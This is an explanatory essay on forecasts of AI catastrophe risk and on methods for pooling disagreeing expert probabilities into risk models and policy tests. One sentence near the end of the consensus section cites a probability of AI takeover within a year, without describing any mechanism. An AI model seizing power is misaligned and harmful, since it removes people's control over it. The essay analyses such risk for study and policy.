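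The skeptics' best crux depends on a 2030 survey of the superforecasters from the 2022 tournament. Until then, the nearest substitute is the views of other superforecasters, which the institute's panel collects regularly.

### A panel that answers more than once

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel is a three-year project that surveys 339 experts about once a month, along with superforecasters and members of the public. Not everyone answers every survey, or *wave*. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports answers from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. The experts were 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 staff at policy research organisations. They are a much broader group than the AI experts in the 2022 tournament.

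The panelists forecast the probability of events, such as AI solving a Millennium Prize problem; quantities, such as AI's share of US electricity use in 2030; and the dates by which something has a 25%, 50% and 75% chance of happening. In some waves they give two forecasts, first assuming slow AI progress and then rapid progress. Each wave has a theme, and past themes include robotics, science, geopolitics and AI research.

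A repeated panel can show whether the same people change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute first repeated a question in April and May 2026, nine months after the original wave. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the two sets of answers. The question used a ten-point scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, on which credit cards are a 7 ("technology of the decade"), electricity is an 8 ("century"), agriculture is a 9 ("millennium") and the rise of humans is a 10. Panelists divided 100% among the levels that AI might reach by 2040.

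| | First wave | Nine months later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

These are the average expected levels among people who answered both times. The gap between experts and superforecasters roughly halved, from 0.36 to 0.17, and the superforecasters moved more. In the 2022 tournament, all of the narrowing had come from the experts. Nine months of events moved superforecasters towards the experts' view of AI's importance more than the experts' arguments had moved them towards the experts' view of extinction.

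The averages don't show that most people hardly changed their answers. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, 74% stayed within one point of their first answer, 15% rose by more than a point and 11% fell by more than a point. Some of the movement is probably ordinary day-to-day variation in people's answers.

The superforecasters no longer expect slower progress than the experts. In 2022, their median date for an advanced AI system was 2060, and the experts' was 2046. In the 2026 wave, the superforecasters' median date for artificial general intelligence was 2047 and the experts' was 2050, both assuming it arrives this century. The definitions and participants changed between the two surveys, so comparing them doesn't show how far anyone's forecast moved. The superforecasters also expected AI to be able to do eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2028,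 two years before the experts' median date.

Even these newer forecasts may be too slow. In April 2026, the median expert expected the best AI at the end of the year to manage 3.4-hour tasks at 80% success. Before the survey closed in May, METR reported a model at 3.1 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that benchmark results had already outpaced most panelists' near-term forecasts in an earlier wave.

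### Whether the panel has become more worried

None of this shows that superforecasters now think catastrophe is more likely. A technology can be both as important as electricity and safe. Even the skeptics gave a 90% chance of very powerful AI by 2100 when asked in 2023. In the 2026 survey, 69.8% of superforecasters and 57.5% of experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the US over the next 20 years.

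The panel's catastrophe estimates, including the median expert's 5% by 2100, come from the next wave, in May and June 2026. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives no matching figure for superforecasters, but reports that they were more likely than experts (70% against 62%) to expect a smaller disaster, one that kills 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050.

In 2022, the median AI expert in the tournament had put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, on nearly the same definition, at 12%. The fall to 5% in 2026 does not show that experts have become less worried. The 2022 figure comes from 32 AI experts, and the 2026 one from a panel that includes many economists and policy researchers. One would expect such a fall from adding people with lower estimates, even if nobody had changed their mind.

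Researchers can check whether the panel's experts change their estimates as they said they would. If AI progresses rapidly up to 2030, the median expert's estimate of the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 should rise from 5% to about 10%. If it progresses slowly, the estimate should fall to about 2%. The gap is proportionally wider for a catastrophe by 2030, at 1% with rapid progress and 0.08% with slow progress. The panelists also expect rapid progress to bring benefits, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* mentions a possible ten-year jump in life expectancy.

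Someone will have to decide whether progress was rapid, which can be awkward. In an early question, the institute asked panelists to predict how the panel would eventually classify AI progress, so that the answers could be scored. At first it reported these answers as the panelists' own probabilities, but the two can differ. Suppose a panelist gives rapid progress a 10% chance, and thinks that 80% of the panel would recognise it if it came and 20% would wrongly report it if it didn't. That panelist should predict that 26% of the panel will choose "rapid" (0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 20%).

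A pseudonymous critic, titotal, set this out in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* and also argued that many respondents had probably misread such a long question. The institute corrected the wording of its report but maintained that its main findings stood. The critic recommends asking directly for the probability of each scenario and adding separate questions that researchers can score. This also matters for the conditional forecasts, because experts can avoid raising their estimates by deciding that progress wasn't rapid.

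Other surveys measure different attitudes. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a November 2026 survey favored slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. Support for a slowdown doesn't translate into a probability, since one of the 2023 skeptics thought that a 1% risk of a vast disaster called for the same policy as a 25% risk. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* used the Delphi method, in which experts answer, see a summary of the group's answers and then answer again. It is good for finding a group's shared priorities, but it encourages agreement, so it is a poor way to track how much a disagreement has narrowed.

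### Asking the machines

Since September 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute has also published forecasts by AI models. Its *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) asks four of the most capable models for the probabilities of various disasters and reports the median. The models at launch were GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 Pro, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. Every week, each model chooses its own web searches, reads sources, and gives its probabilities with a short explanation.

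| Chance of an AI-caused catastrophe | AI models, September 2026 | Median expert, May–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% |
| By 2050 | 6% | 2% |
| By 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |

The models don't get tired, so they can answer many more questions than people can. They could also show within days how a forecaster responds to a particular event, whereas the 2023 participants could only predict their own responses. But the institute picks the highest-scoring models and will presumably replace them as better ones appear, so a change in the weekly median could come from either new evidence or a new model.

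The effect could be large, because the models' estimates for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. If a new model that matched the lowest estimate replaced the model with the highest, the median would fall from 6% to between 3% and 3.75%, even if nothing in the world had changed. Running the old and new models side by side for a few months would separate the two causes, as a weather service does when it replaces a thermometer.

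AIRO also collects conditional forecasts. Each model predicts the best score any AI will have on an index of general ability six months later, then estimates the risk if the score is higher or lower than expected. When the models assumed a score at the 75th percentile of their own predictions, their estimates of the probability of a catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. That would raise the median estimate from 0.47% to about 0.67%.

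There are good reasons to doubt these answers in particular. Alexander talked to the institute's researchers and writes that, about a year earlier, they had tested AI models on conditional questions and found that the models did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The models didn't seem to fully understand the idea of a conditional question. In November 2026, the experts he spoke to thought AI was still worse at these questions than top superforecasters, but they expected gradual improvement and were preparing a benchmark to measure it.

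Conditional forecasts also mix what an event would cause with what it would reveal, a problem that the 2023 participants had too. Alexander describes a possible solution for AI models, in which a forecaster estimates the probability of every combination of the relevant factors and then compares combinations that differ only in the event of interest. Ten yes-or-no factors make 1,024 combinations, which an AI could estimate at modest expense. People could hardly do this, since the 16 combinations in the institute's conditional-tree project were so laborious that the researchers asked only the superforecasters to estimate them.

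Such forecasts are hard to test because history happens only once. The institute's researchers are using *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which players build civilisations. They can load a saved game, change one thing and replay it many times to measure the change's effect. Success at the game wouldn't prove that a model understands AI policy, but a model that can't separate causes from clues in the game probably can't do it in the real world either.

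Alexander says that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year, though some experts he consulted didn't see a problem. If AI models tend to underestimate it as people do, their estimates of risk will presumably be too low to the extent that risk depends on the speed of progress. Matching superforecasters' accuracy on elections and oil prices doesn't help much with this, since superforecasters gave the Olympiad result a 2.3% chance.

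### Whether agreement can come in time

In May 2026 Cotra asked whether people could agree about AI's dangers soon enough to act on them. Cotra is worried about those dangers, but has some sympathy with critics who say that estimates of existential risk are too unreliable to guide policy. *Science and speculation* starts its argument by comparing science to a court. A court excludes rumors even when they are good evidence, and science likewise admits only certain kinds of evidence, which makes it slower than a perfect reasoner. Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how much carbon dioxide emissions would warm the planet. Scientists took about 80 years to broadly agree on global warming, and the UN's climate panel published its first report 94 years after his estimate.

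Strict standards of evidence cause delay, but they produce evidence strong enough to convince people whatever they believed at first. Cotra thinks that relaxing these standards would help people who want to ban vaccines more than it would help people who want careful rules on AI. But for AI, the same standards have "a serious chance of getting us killed", because the technology is changing faster than researchers can study it.

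Cotra's example is a controlled trial by METR, which found that early 2025 AI tools made experienced programmers slightly slower at their own work. When the researchers tried to repeat the trial with tools from late 2025, the design no longer worked, because programmers who didn't want to risk having to work without AI dropped out or changed which tasks they worked on. A result can be out of date before anyone has confirmed it, and improvements in the tools can prevent researchers from measuring their effect reliably.

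Cotra is still fairly hopeful. Ten or fifteen years ago, much of the writing imagined superintelligence arriving without warning. Instead there are many weaker systems to study, and some old arguments are over. People used to debate whether anyone would build AI agents, connect them to the internet or let them run without supervision, and companies have done all three. More researchers take catastrophic risks seriously with each new model. Cotra expects agreement to come from a messy mix of experiments, argument and seeing whose predictions turn out right, and thinks AI could speed this up.

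The evidence from forecasters supports part of this. Superforecasters and experts on the panel have moved closer together on how much AI will matter, and events seem to be the reason. But Cotra's list of settled questions is about what people have built, and in 2023 the two camps already largely agreed on what would be built in the long run. They disagreed about the consequences, and neither camp expected to learn much from most of the cruxes that have come close to resolving.

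Cotra's aim is also more modest than getting both camps to agree on the chance of extinction. She wants a consensus "robust enough to motivate serious technical standards", which would only need agreement on what AI systems can do and how they misbehave. That seems much more achievable, since people whose risk estimates differ a hundredfold could accept the same test results.

One reader asked Cotra how likely such a consensus was to come in time, and the essay gives no number. The answer depends on when the danger arrives, which is part of the dispute. The skeptics of 2023 spread their probability of severe harm over the next thousand years, so for them a consensus in 2035 would come early enough. If Christiano is right that a takeover within a year is closer to 10% likely than to 1%, a large part of the danger could come before 2030, by which time most of the cruxes and the next batch of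 tournament questions will have answers.

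## Putting an unresolved disagreement into a risk model

At the end of the 2023 exercise, the median skeptic's estimate was 0.12% and the median concerned participant's was 20%. Anyone building a risk model has to decide how to use both estimates, and the rules give little guidance. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers of the most advanced models to estimate and model risks with "state of the art" methods. But *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out that the code doesn't define the term and that there is no consensus on what it means. Two developers could consult the same experts, combine their answers differently, and report risks that differ by a factor of six.

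### Three pooling rules

Pooling means combining several people's probabilities into one number by a fixed rule. The table applies three rules to the camps' final medians.

| Rule | Result | Makes sense if |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 10.1% | One camp is right, and each is equally likely to be that camp |
| Geometric mean of the odds | 1.7% | Both camps have the same evidence and read it differently |
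| Product of the odds | 0.03% | Each camp started from even odds and has separate evidence |

The plain average suits a modeller who thinks that one camp is right about AI but can't tell which. The modeller's own probability should then be half of 0.12% plus half of 20%, or about 10%. The equal weights are the weak point, because the organisers' decision to recruit 11 people for each camp isn't evidence about who is right. The average also depends almost entirely on the concerned camp's number.

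The geometric mean uses odds, which here are about 1 to 832 and 1 to 4. The square root of 832 × 4 is about 58, so the pooled odds are 1 to 58, a probability of 1.7%. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), the CSET report that recommends Belief and Plausibility, suggests this kind of pooling when experts have read the same material and reached different conclusions, which describes the 2023 camps fairly well.

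The geometric mean also handles new evidence more consistently. Suppose an event occurs that both camps consider twice as likely if a catastrophe is coming. The modeller can update each camp's estimate and then pool them, or pool first and then update. The geometric mean gives about 3.4% in either order, while the plain average gives 16.8% when updating comes first and 18.3% when pooling comes first. Statisticians call the geometric mean's consistency here *external Bayesianity*.

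The weakness of pooling forecasts by the geometric mean of odds is its sensitivity to very small probabilities. Pooling the 2023 skeptic's mistyped forecast of one in a billion with 20% gives 0.0016%, while the corrected forecast of one in a million gives 0.05%, a thirtyfold difference. If anyone forecasts zero, the pooled result is zero regardless of the other forecasts.

Multiplying the two camps' odds gives a probability of catastrophe below both estimates. Relative to a 50% prior, even the concerned camp's 20% implies some evidence against catastrophe, and the rule adds this to the skeptics' evidence. That would be right if the evidence were independent, as when two doctors run different tests on the same patient. But the two camps have read many of the same essays, so the rule wrongly counts their shared evidence twice.

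The median of all 22 final forecasts is a poor way to avoid the choice, because it comes from the two people least typical of their camps. It is 2.2%, halfway between the most worried skeptic, at 2%, and the least worried concerned participant, at 2.4%.

### When to pool in a chain

Models of AI risk often multiply probabilities along a chain of steps. Joe Carlsmith's 2021 report on power-seeking AI used six steps. The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project (MTAIR), from about the same time, tried to map the wider debate as a diagram of linked claims. In such models, the result can depend on whether the modeller pools the two sides' probabilities before or after multiplying along the chain.

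Suppose the concerned camp gives a 0.5 chance that someone builds a dangerous system and a 0.4 chance that it then causes a catastrophe. The skeptics give 0.05 and 0.02. Multiplying each camp's two numbers gives 0.2 and 0.001, which average about 0.10. If the modeller instead averages the camps' numbers at each step and then multiplies, the result is 0.275 × 0.21, or about 0.058.

The second method gives a lower number because it mixes the camps' views. It is the same as averaging four chains, including two that match neither camp's view. One multiplies the concerned camp's first number by the skeptics' second (0.5 × 0.02 = 0.01), and the other multiplies the skeptics' first number by the concerned camp's second (0.05 × 0.4 = 0.02).

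Another way to see the mistake is to consider what the modeller learns if someone does build a dangerous system. The concerned camp thought this was ten times as likely as the skeptics did, so a modeller who had trusted the camps equally should now trust the concerned camp ten times as much as the skeptics. The probability for the second step is then (10 × 0.4 + 0.02) ÷ 11, or about 0.365, and 0.275 × 0.365 is again about 0.10.

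The relative difference grows with the length of the chain. If a skeptic gives each of five steps 25% and a concerned person gives each 72.5%, averaging their final estimates gives 10.1%, while averaging at every step gives 2.8%. Averaging at every step can also overstate the risk. If one expert gives two steps 50% and 10% and another gives them 10% and 50%, both put the overall risk at 5%, but averaging each step first gives 9%.

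Order matters less with the geometric mean of the odds. In the two-step example, pooling the camps' products gives 1.6%, and pooling each step first gives 1.9%. Order also doesn't matter for a step on which the camps agree. Both camps in 2023 put the chance of powerful AI by 2100 at about 90%, so a modeller could safely pool that step. Pooling every step is reasonable if a person's answer to one question doesn't help predict their answer to the next.

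### Keeping the camps apart

A modeller can also refuse to reduce the disagreement to one number. The table uses the two-step chain, except in the last row, which uses the camps' starting estimates of 0.1% and 25%.

| Method | Inputs | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Separate runs | Each camp's number for every step | Two results, 0.1% and 20% |
| Logic tree | The options at each step, and a weight for each path | A spread of results from 0.1% to 20%, averaging 8.3% |
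| Intervals | The lowest and highest credible number for each step | A range from 0.1% to 20% |
| Belief and Plausibility | Each camp's evidence for, evidence against and ignorance | Belief of 0.07%, Plausibility of 50% |

**Separate runs**, one for each camp, are the simplest method, and they let a reader see which steps divide the camps. But a reader can then pick the result they like. Two runs also make each camp look more united than it is. The skeptics' final forecasts in 2023, for example, ranged from one in a million to 2%. One person's complete set of answers is a safer input than a set of medians, which may be inconsistent with each other.

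**Logic trees** are common in earthquake hazard studies. Seismologists may disagree about how large an earthquake a fault can produce, or how quickly the shaking weakens with distance. Each disagreement becomes a fork in the tree. Each path through the forks is a complete model with its own weight, and the weights add up to one.

The two-step AI example has four paths. If the modeller gives 40% of the weight to each camp's own path and 10% to each mixed one, the average is

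0.4 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.01 ≈ 0.083.

The weights on the mixed paths represent how independent the two disagreements are. The average is 0.10 with no mixed paths and 0.058 with four equally weighted paths, so the tree makes the choice about the order of pooling explicit.

The tree's average can mislead because 96% of it comes from a single path, so a modeller should also report that 60% of the weight lies on results of 2% or less. Seismologists can check some branches of their own trees against recordings of small earthquakes, but the weights on the AI branches would be based almost entirely on judgement. The tree also leaves out any possibility that nobody thought of.

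**Intervals** need no weights, because the modeller multiplies the lowest numbers together and then the highest. But the resulting range can extend beyond every expert's own estimate. The two experts who agreed on 5% for different reasons would produce a range of 1% to 25%. With many experts, the most extreme people determine the ends. Everyone's final forecasts from 2023 would give a range from one in a million to 55%, which is too wide to be much use to a government.

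A method from finance could narrow the range. *Diversified-Risk-Perception Risk Measures and Portfolio Selection* (2026) describes a set of possible weights for competing models, with more weight for the pessimistic ones when the models disagree strongly. If a modeller allowed the concerned camp any weight from 50% to 80%, the most pessimistic result would be 16%. But a group could raise the estimate by exaggerating its disagreement.

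**Belief and Plausibility** are calculated from three numbers that add up to one: how certain an expert is that the catastrophe will happen, how certain they are that it won't, and how much they don't know. Belief is the first number, and Plausibility is the sum of the first and third. Dividing the first number by the sum of the first two leaves out the ignorance and gives an ordinary probability.

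Lohn uses this to show that the camps might disagree less than their probabilities suggest. Suppose the skeptics are 0.05% certain of a catastrophe, 49.95% certain that there won't be one and 50% ignorant, which gives them a probability of 0.1%. Suppose the concerned are also 0.05% certain of a catastrophe, but only 0.15% certain that there won't be one and 99.8% ignorant, which gives them a probability of 25%. The camps would then agree on how strong the evidence for a catastrophe is and disagree about the evidence against it. Nobody asked the participants to break down their views this way, so this is only a possibility.

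*Dempster's rule* combines two experts' estimates by multiplying their numbers, discarding the combinations that contradict each other, and rescaling the rest. *Yager's rule* counts the contradictory combinations as extra ignorance instead of discarding them. For the two camps above, both rules give a Belief of about 0.07% and a Plausibility of about 50%.

The results can vary widely with the assumptions. Lohn gives the example of two experts who are 15% and 20% confident of a catastrophe. If the rest of each expert's confidence counts as ignorance, their combined Belief is 32% and their Plausibility is 100%. If it counts as certainty of no catastrophe, Dempster's rule gives 4.2% for both measures, while Yager's rule gives a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 32%. Lohn calls these "strange and varied outcomes" an important shortcoming. It is also unclear how to turn the two measures into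 an expected loss, which many users of a risk model want.

### Weighting the camps by their record

An obvious way to choose weights is to check who has been right before. In Cooke's method, experts answer some questions whose answers the organisers already know, and the more accurate experts get more weight on the question of interest. *Scalable Delphi* (2026), a paper on using language models to estimate risks, credits Cooke (1991) with formalising this approach and lists performance weighting among the standard practices in high-stakes fields.

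The answer would depend heavily on the test questions. As an illustration, the 2022 tournament's experts can stand in for the concerned camp and its superforecasters for the skeptics. The two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 resolved questions, so the plain average stays at 10.1%. On a typical one of the four AI results, the experts had given about 2.5 times the superforecasters' probability, and weighting the camps by that ratio would raise the average to 14.3%. Treating all four results as independent would make the ratio 65 to 1 and the average 19.7%.

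None of these weights is clearly right for a question about 2100, because the AI results are about how fast the technology would improve, while the 2023 camps disagreed mostly about its consequences. The tournament's short-range scores were also almost uncorrelated with long-range risk estimates.

If someone's forecasts of AI's abilities and of its effects come from the same theory, a correct forecast of abilities should make us trust their forecast of effects more. That is why, in the two-step chain, we trusted the concerned camp ten times as much as the other camp after the first step. The logic tree also allows the two forecasts to be only partly linked. With 10% of the weight on each mixed path, a modeller who sees the first step happen should raise the weight on the concerned camp's second number from 50% to 75%, compared with 91% if there were no mixed paths.

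Ordinary weights also have to add up to one, so lowering one camp's weight raises the other's. Lohn describes a method that lets an analyst distrust both. If the analyst considers an expert only 30% reliable, the expert's 20% for catastrophe and 80% against become 6% and 24%, and the remaining 70% is assigned to ignorance. This may be fairer when neither camp has a track record on the question.

### What recent AI risk models do

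One of the most detailed recent models comes from the research organisation SaferAI. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much AI would add to the damage from nine kinds of cyberattack. For each kind, it multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success and the damage from a successful attack.

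A panel of people made the estimates for only one of the nine kinds of attack, ransomware attacks on small companies. Of the 43 cybersecurity experts approached, nine agreed to take part. Each had to give about 50 estimates, each with a lowest and highest plausible value and their confidence in that range. The experts then discussed their answers in a workshop run by superforecasters and revised them. For the other eight kinds of attack, a language model simulated five experts.

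The simulation picks one expert at random, draws every number in the chain from that person's answers, multiplies them, and repeats this many times. It therefore averages complete chains and never combines one expert's number of attackers with another's chance of success. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025), SaferAI's companion paper, says this captures the uncertainty when an expert's estimates are correlated. It also considers interval-based methods and belief measures, but notes that they can need a lot of computation.

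On the ransomware model, the human panel expected AI to increase the total risk far more than the panel simulated by a language model did, in some cases over ten times as much. The two panels' probabilities never differed by more than 15%, but the simulated panel's estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. If two quantities are each 70% lower, their product is about 11 times smaller. Experts can therefore nearly agree on every probability in a model and still disagree greatly about its result.

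The average of the human panel's results was also above the middle half of them, which means a few very high results raised it. Experts whose estimates were far from the group's didn't reliably give wider ranges. The correlation between distance from the group and width of range ran from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers to make decisions, but think the model is useful for comparing and ranking risks.

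*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) instead recommends combining the experts' opinions on each uncertain quantity into a single distribution before putting it into the network. If the experts split into two camps, one more pessimistic than the other at every step, this could understate the average risk, as in the two-step chain.

*Modeling Local Exploit Hazard* (2026) estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a software weakness in a particular organisation. It combines experts' median and 90th percentile estimates, weighted by their self-rated expertise. The pooled distribution preserves disagreement, so two camps would appear as two humps. But the first version of the model uses only a single number from that distribution in the rest of the calculation, which removes the disagreement. Self-rated expertise is also a doubtful basis for weights, because confident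 people may rate themselves too highly.

Survey averages can also hide opposing camps. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), the Delphi study behind the University of Queensland's figures, reports an average estimate of 21.5% for the chance of catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities by 2030, with a 95% confidence interval of 16.9% to 26.4%. The interval shows how precisely the survey measured the average, not how far panelists disagreed. A panel of about 70 people split evenly between 1% and 42% would produce nearly the same average and interval.

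Saeri and colleagues also warn against combining their 24 risks as if they were independent. Eighteen independent risks of 10% each would imply an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe, but a single cause could produce several of these harms at once.

Jackson and colleagues report that a workshop of 22 specialists was moving towards using several models instead of one. If models with different assumptions give similar results, the results are more credible. If they don't, comparing them helps identify the assumptions that matter most. The models can be combined through *Bayesian model averaging*, which weather forecasters use to give more weight to models that have predicted well. Models of AI catastrophe, however, have no such record. Most current models also assume that their inputs are unrelated, partly because a model with ten inputs has 45 pairs to consider.

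### Actions both camps could support

A government often needs to know only whether a risk is large enough to justify a particular action. Jackson and colleagues note that two models can give very different estimates of damage and still rank the possible interventions in the same order.

An action is worth its cost if the probability of the catastrophe, multiplied by the share of the risk the action removes and by the size of the loss, is greater than the cost. The break-even probability is therefore

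cost ÷ (share of risk removed × loss).

The table uses invented costs and effects, and counts an existential catastrophe as a loss of $1,000 trillion. That is about ten years of world output, which is surely too little.

| Action | Cost | Share of risk removed | Break-even probability | Worth it at 0.12%? | Worth it at 20%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting of serious AI incidents | $2 billion | 1% | 0.02% | Yes | Yes |
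| One-year pause in development | $1 trillion | 10% | 1% | No | Yes |
| Permanent ban on advanced AI | $300 trillion | 100% | 30% | No | No |

On these numbers, the camps can agree to support incident reporting and reject the ban without resolving their disagreement about the risk. Only the recommendation on the pause depends on which camp's estimate is used. Both pooled estimates, 1.7% and 10.1%, are above the pause's break-even probability, so a modeller who used either pooling rule would recommend the pause and might never notice that the skeptics' own estimate counts against it. If the pause removed only 2% of the risk, its break-even probability would be 5%, and the recommendation would depend on the pooling rule.

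The real calculation is harder because the camps also disagree about the other columns. In 2023, an enforced international pause would have reassured the concerned camp far more than the skeptics, which suggests that the concerned camp also expects a pause to do more good. But the concerned camp thought an excellent future was nearly three times as likely as the skeptics did, so by its own estimates a delay would also sacrifice more. A proper test would use each camp's full set of estimates, including the benefits and losses it expects.

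Some evidence suggests that people can agree on priorities across a fairly wide range of risk estimates. The 2022 superforecasters and experts differed about eightfold on the probability of extinction from AI, but both groups ranked AI first for extra spending. Some of the 2023 skeptics called their own estimates far too high for comfort. People who agree on priorities may still disagree on the total budget, however. Someone who puts the risk at 20% might want to spend a hundred times as much on the same projects as someone who puts it at 0.12%.

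Fixed safety limits can be tested in the same way. American aviation rules require failures that would prevent a safe landing to happen less than once in a billion flight hours. If a regulator tolerated at most a one in 10,000 chance of existential catastrophe this century, both camps' medians would be over the limit, and the regulator wouldn't need to choose between them. With a limit of 1%, only the pessimists' median would be over it, so the regulator would have to choose.

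### Whether such numbers belong in policy

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who expect AI to be a normal technology, argued in a 2024 essay that existential risk probabilities are "too unreliable to inform policy". A probability can rest on past frequencies, a well-tested theory or personal judgement. No AI has caused an extinction, and nobody has a theory for calculating the chance of one, so the estimates rest on judgement, and nobody can check how good it is. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to prefer policies that would help even if the risk were negligible.

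Some people who model these risks accept much of this. Lohn thinks a single probability is a poor way to express what experts know, and warns that Belief and Plausibility are also attempts "to quantify the unknowable". Jackson and colleagues admit that nobody can validate a model of catastrophe without seeing the outcomes it predicts. But they argue that waiting for those outcomes would defeat the purpose, and that a model only needs to help people make reasonable decisions under uncertainty.

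Murray, Barrett and colleagues add that numbers are easier to prove wrong than words. If a model predicts that AI will multiply the damage from cyberattacks by ten and the damage doesn't rise, someone has to revise the model, whereas a prediction of "significantly" more damage fits almost any outcome. This is a good reply for cybercrime, where the damage recurs every year, but it is weaker for biological weapons and hardly works for human extinction. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) observes that cyber experts can draw on decades of incident data, while the base rate of sophisticated modern biological attacks is effectively zero.

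Cotra strongly disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about how dangerous AI is, but she accepts that society should treat speculative claims differently from established ones. She objects, however, to using "speculative" to mean "wrong". Arrhenius's early estimate of global warming, for example, was also speculative.

Another reply is that a government can't avoid taking a position on the probability. If it accepts the table's costs and effects but refuses the one-year pause, it is acting as if the risk were below 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that a state shouldn't restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Their argument is about legitimacy, so it would apply even if the concerned camp turned out to be right. It is strongest against measures like the pause, where the decision depends on whose estimate the government uses, and weak against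 incident reporting, which is justified even on the skeptics' estimate.
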